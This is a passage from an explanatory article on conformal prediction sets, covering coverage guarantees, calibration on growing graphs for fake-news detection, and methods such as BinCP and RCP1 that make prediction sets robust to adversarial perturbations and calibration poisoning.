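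Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that a partial guarantee is better than none. They accept that it improves security, but think overconfidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. They rely mainly on a comparison with privacy guarantees, which companies can turn into advertising, rather than on evidence about people who use robustness certificates. Their argument is strongest against a bare claim that a model is "certified", because a specific claim, such as that a particular vote will survive ten deleted edges with 99% confidence, is much harder to misread.

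## How do prediction sets add a guarantee about uncertainty?

Unlike a robustness certificate, conformal prediction gives a guarantee about the true label. The *coverage* is the probability that a prediction set contains this label, and the user chooses it in advance.

Bojchevski wants this guarantee because models' reported confidence is usually unreliable. Zargarbashi, Antonelli and Bojchevski (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Graph Neural Networks*, noted that models are often overconfident, so answers given with 99% confidence may be wrong far more than 1% of the time. Most other ways of measuring uncertainty need heavy computation, retraining or changes to the model. Most also assume that examples are independent, which linked nodes in a graph are not. Conformal prediction can be added to any trained model, and its guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is very inaccurate.

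### A set for a road sign

In an example from Bojchevski's 2026 slides, a model classifying a road sign assigns 60% to "stop", 30% to "yield", 6% to "turn" and 4% to "go". Conformal prediction treats these numbers as scores and doesn't require them to be true probabilities. It only needs a minimum score, below which a label is left out of the prediction set.

An engineer can work this out from a *calibration set* of labeled examples that the model did not train on. Suppose she has 99 photographs of signs and wants 90% coverage. She notes the score the model gave to each photograph's true label and takes the tenth-lowest score as her threshold. If the threshold is 0.25, every new sign gets all the labels that score at least 0.25. The set for this sign is "stop" and "yield". A sign with 99% for "stop" would get only that label.

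Together, the score of the new sign's true label and the 99 calibration scores make 100 scores. If the order of the 100 examples carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The prediction set misses the true label only if the new score is below the threshold, which means it is among the ten lowest. Ignoring ties, this happens with probability 10/100, so the coverage is 90%.

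The argument holds for any distribution of photographs and a model of any quality, as long as the 100 examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence.

A bad model therefore gets the same 90% coverage as a good one, but with larger sets. Even a procedure that ignored the photograph would have 90% coverage if it output all four labels 90% of the time and no labels otherwise, so researchers also compare methods by the average size of their sets.

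### What the 90% averages over

Bojchevski illustrated the main limit of the guarantee with a slide showing 90% coverage overall, but 100% in one group and 80% in another. With road signs, the groups might be equal numbers of day and night photographs. The guarantee would hold, but coverage for a driver at night would be only 80%. The engineer could calibrate separately for day and night, but only for groups she has thought of and has enough labeled examples for. A guarantee for each input would solve the problem, but Zargarbashi and colleagues cite proofs that such a guarantee is impossible without strong, unrealistic assumptions.

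The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Once the engineer has fixed her 99 photographs, her long-run coverage depends on which ones she happened to draw. It follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points. About 6% of calibration sets would leave her with coverage below 85% for as long as she kept that threshold. With 999 photographs, the standard deviation falls to about one point.

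### Graphs that keep growing

Zargarbashi and colleagues proved in 2023 that conformal prediction applies to the stories and accounts in a fake-news network if the graph is fixed, even though these nodes affect one another's scores. The engineer picks her calibration nodes at random from those whose labels were not used to train the GNN. The GNN's scores don't depend on which of these nodes she uses for calibration and which for testing, so the scores are exchangeable. Kexin Huang and coauthors independently proved a similar result in *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks* (2023) and left growing graphs and robustness to future work.

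The 2023 paper by Bojchevski's group also introduced DAPS, which makes the sets smaller by blending each node's scores with the average scores of its neighbors. Suppose a story scores 0.55 for "fake" and 0.45 for "genuine", while its neighbors average 0.85 and 0.15. An equal blend gives 0.70 and 0.30. If the threshold is 0.4 before and after blending, the set shrinks from both labels to just "fake". The guarantee still holds because the blending treats all nodes alike, but the sets get smaller only if linked nodes tend to share a label.

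Real networks grow, which breaks the guarantee. Suppose the engineer calibrates on Monday, and on Tuesday new accounts share some of her calibration stories. The GNN would now score those stories differently, but her threshold still comes from Monday's scores. A story that arrives on Tuesday gets its score from Tuesday's graph, so its rank among Monday's scores is no longer random.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2024), in *Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, proposed recomputing the calibration scores on the current graph before each prediction. If nodes arrive in random order, a new account is as likely to affect a calibration story as a test story, so calibration and test scores shift in the same way and the guarantee holds again. They simulated this on seven datasets with a 90% coverage target. With the old threshold, coverage differed from the target by an average of 2.7 to 6.4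 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Recomputing reduced this to between 0.04 and 1.25 points.

However, it is unrealistic to assume that nodes arrive at random. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski cite a mathematical result that a growing graph of this kind almost surely has either no edges or a number of edges that grows with the square of the number of nodes. If such a social network doubled in size, each user would have about twice as many connections, but real networks are much sparser.

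They therefore considered a second case, in which edges arrive in random order and each node appears with its first edge. An account with ten edges then has ten chances to appear early and enter the calibration set, so well-connected accounts are overrepresented. Weighting each calibration node by one divided by its number of edges corrects for this and restores the guarantee. In simulations of this case, the weighted method was off by 0.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 to 7.8 for the old threshold.

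Zargarbashi and Bojchevski acknowledge that real networks may not satisfy either assumption. A breaking news event, for example, can bring in thousands of similar accounts and stories at once. They also warn that users must choose when to evaluate a node before seeing its prediction set. The guarantee doesn't apply if a moderator reruns the model every hour until a story gets a single label.

In Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's simulations, the old threshold usually gave coverage above 90%. They still count this as a failure because the sets are larger than necessary and, as they note on their poster for the paper, nobody knows in practice which way the coverage will drift. It fell below the target in a later test by Xu, Lu and Giannakis (2026). In *Graph-Localized Coverage for Conformal Prediction on Inductive Graphs*, they ran DAPS on graphs whose nodes arrived over time, and its coverage on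 CiteSeer was only 73.4% against a target of 90%. The test is a little unfair to DAPS, which Bojchevski's group built mainly for fixed graphs, and it did not include the 2024 corrections. But it shows how far coverage can fall when an engineer uses the method outside its assumptions.

Xu and colleagues propose instead adjusting the threshold after each prediction, depending on whether the set contained the true label. This method doesn't require exchangeability, and its coverage was within about 0.2 points of the target on all seven of their graphs. But it needs the true label after every prediction, so a fake-news platform would have to fact-check every story and would then have little use for the detector.

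Their results also support the criticism of average coverage. In their tests of edge prediction on CiteSeer, one method had 91.1% coverage overall, but its coverage in the worst region of similar cases was 5.4 points from the target. Their own method, which also adjusts the threshold locally, reduced this gap to 0.17 points. Its coverage is still an average over similar cases, and they note that it does not guarantee coverage for each class or for any chosen subgroup.

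### Keeping the true label in the set under attack

One of Bojchevski's slides reads "Conformal prediction is not robust". An attacker who slightly alters the photograph of the stop sign might lower the score of "stop" from 0.60 to 0.20. That is below the threshold, so the set would no longer include the true label. The altered photograph is no longer exchangeable with the clean calibration examples, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) found in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* that very small perturbations lowered the coverage of an ordinary image model to nearly zero.

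To repair this, they and others use randomized smoothing again, this time averaging each label's score over the noisy copies. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker can move the input by at most r, a label whose smoothed score is now s can have had a score of at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + r/σ)

on the clean input. As before, Φ is the normal distribution function. The robust set contains every label for which this upper bound reaches the threshold. Any label that belonged in the ordinary set for the clean photograph is therefore in the robust set for the altered one, so the robust set contains the true label at least as often.

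Suppose the four percentages for the road sign are smoothed scores, and the threshold from the smoothed calibration scores is again 0.25. The upper bounds grow with the strength of the attack:

| Label | No attack | r/σ = 0.5 | r/σ = 1 | r/σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Yield | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Turn | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Go | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

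At a ratio of 0.5, the set is still "stop" and "yield". At 1, it also includes "turn". At 1.25, it includes all four labels, so it certainly contains the true one but gives the driver no information. The engineer could lower the ratio by adding more noise, but noisier photographs are harder to classify, so the sets start out larger.

An attacker can also poison the calibration set. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) reports a test on small photographs in which changing just one calibration label lowered coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%, and changing two lowered it to 85.9%. The paper's defense is to use the lowest threshold that the clean labels could have produced, given a limit on how many the attacker changed. This restored coverage to 90%, and the average set grew only from 1.41 labels to about 1.6.

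### From ten thousand samples to one

The first robust method based on smoothing, which Asaf Gendler and coauthors published in 2021 as RSCP, had a gap in its guarantee because it estimated the smoothed scores from a finite number of noisy copies without allowing for errors in the estimates. When others added the correction, the sets often became too large to be useful. In the 2024 experiments by Zargarbashi and colleagues, they contained almost all ten classes at large radii.

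Their own method, CAS, uses the whole distribution of the noisy scores instead of only the average, which gives tighter bounds and smaller sets. But it still needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each input. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski later ran it on ImageNet with 2,000 copies and a 90% target, it returned all 1,000 classes.

Their 2025 method, BinCP, records only whether each noisy score reaches a fixed level. The share of scores that do is easier to estimate reliably than an average score, so about 150 copies were enough on small photographs. BinCP also computes a single certificate for the whole procedure, while CAS needs at least one for each calibration or test example.

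Later that year, *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) introduced RCP1, which needs only one noisy copy of each input. It certifies the coverage rather than the score of each label. The engineer aims for higher coverage than she needs, so that the worst attack can lower it only to 90%. For r/σ = 0.5, she must aim for Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + 0.5), or about 96.3%. With 99 calibration examples, this means using the third-lowest score as the threshold instead of the tenth-lowest. At a ratio of 1.25, she would need 99.4%, which is more than 99 examples can support, so every set would again contain all the labels.

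RCP1's sets were about as large as those BinCP produced with 64 to 128 copies. For 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a large model, RCP1 took 2 minutes and 46 seconds, compared with almost six hours for BinCP with 128 copies. But RCP1's guarantee is weaker than BinCP's. BinCP's robust set covers an altered input whenever the ordinary set would have covered the clean one, apart from a small allowance for sampling error. RCP1 guarantees 90% coverage only on average over the random noise, and an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break that guarantee. The same photograph can also get a small set on one run and a large one on the next.

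The group's latest method, FLoR, is designed to produce smaller sets without slowing down the deployed model. According to the abstract of *Front-Loaded Robust Conformal Prediction*, which the group presented in 2026, FLoR uses many noisy copies during the one-time calibration but only one or a few for each new input. The abstract reports that, at larger radii, the sets are considerably smaller than those from existing methods of similar speed. Using a few copies per input instead of one also makes the sets more consistent between runs.

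These methods have made robust prediction sets practical for images, but less so for graphs. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski tested BinCP on Cora-ML with a fixed graph, and pointed out that a model can be perfectly robust in that setting by memorizing the clean data. They listed a realistic threat model for growing graphs as an open problem. Restoring coverage as a fake-news network grows and protecting it from attackers therefore still require separate methods.

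### Proofs without noise

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses a *verifier* instead of adding noise. A verifier is a program that analyzes the network itself and calculates limits on its scores for every input within the attack radius, so there is no sampling error to correct. The method also works for predicting numbers and for several ways of measuring an attack, including one that allows a small change to every pixel. Jeary and colleagues reported smaller sets than corrected versions of RSCP in all their comparisons, but they didn't have access to CAS.

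Verifiers need the model's internal parameters and have so far worked only for simpler models and small attacks. Jeary and colleagues used a radius of 0.02 on small photographs, about a tenth of the radii typical for smoothing. At that radius, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that BinCP's sets were half as large as the verifier's. That comparison comes from a competing group, but it suggests that smoothing is the better choice for large image models. Verifiers are still a good option for small networks where users want the same answer on every run.

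Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model* that randomized methods can give formal guarantees only with overly conservative sets. This criticism holds for corrected RSCP but applies less to BinCP, whose sets on ImageNet were only slightly larger with the correction than without it.

More simply, an engineer can calibrate on examples she has attacked herself. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) analyzes how the strength of that attack affects coverage on clean and attacked inputs. But if she relies on one particular attack, a later attacker with a better one could still push coverage below the target. Bojchevski sees this weakness in defenses without a proof.

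### Do the sets help people decide?

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski cite a 2024 study by Cresswell and coauthors in which prediction sets improved both the speed and accuracy of human decisions. It is less clear whether this benefit extends to robust sets, which are larger. A doctor may find two possible diagnoses more useful than one overconfident answer, but a list of every disease would only slow her down.

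In 2023, Zargarbashi and colleagues suggested letting software handle inputs whose set has one label and having an expert look at the rest. This is sensible, but 90% coverage doesn't mean that 90% of the automatic decisions will be right. Suppose 50 of 100 stories get a single label, which is correct for 42 of them, and the other 50 get both labels. Coverage is 92%, but the software is wrong about 8 of the 50 stories it handles alone, or 16%. In the RCP1 experiments on ImageNet, sets of up to five or ten labels contained the true one more often than the target rate. But that result isn't guaranteed, so anyone automating the one-label cases would have to check their error rate separately.
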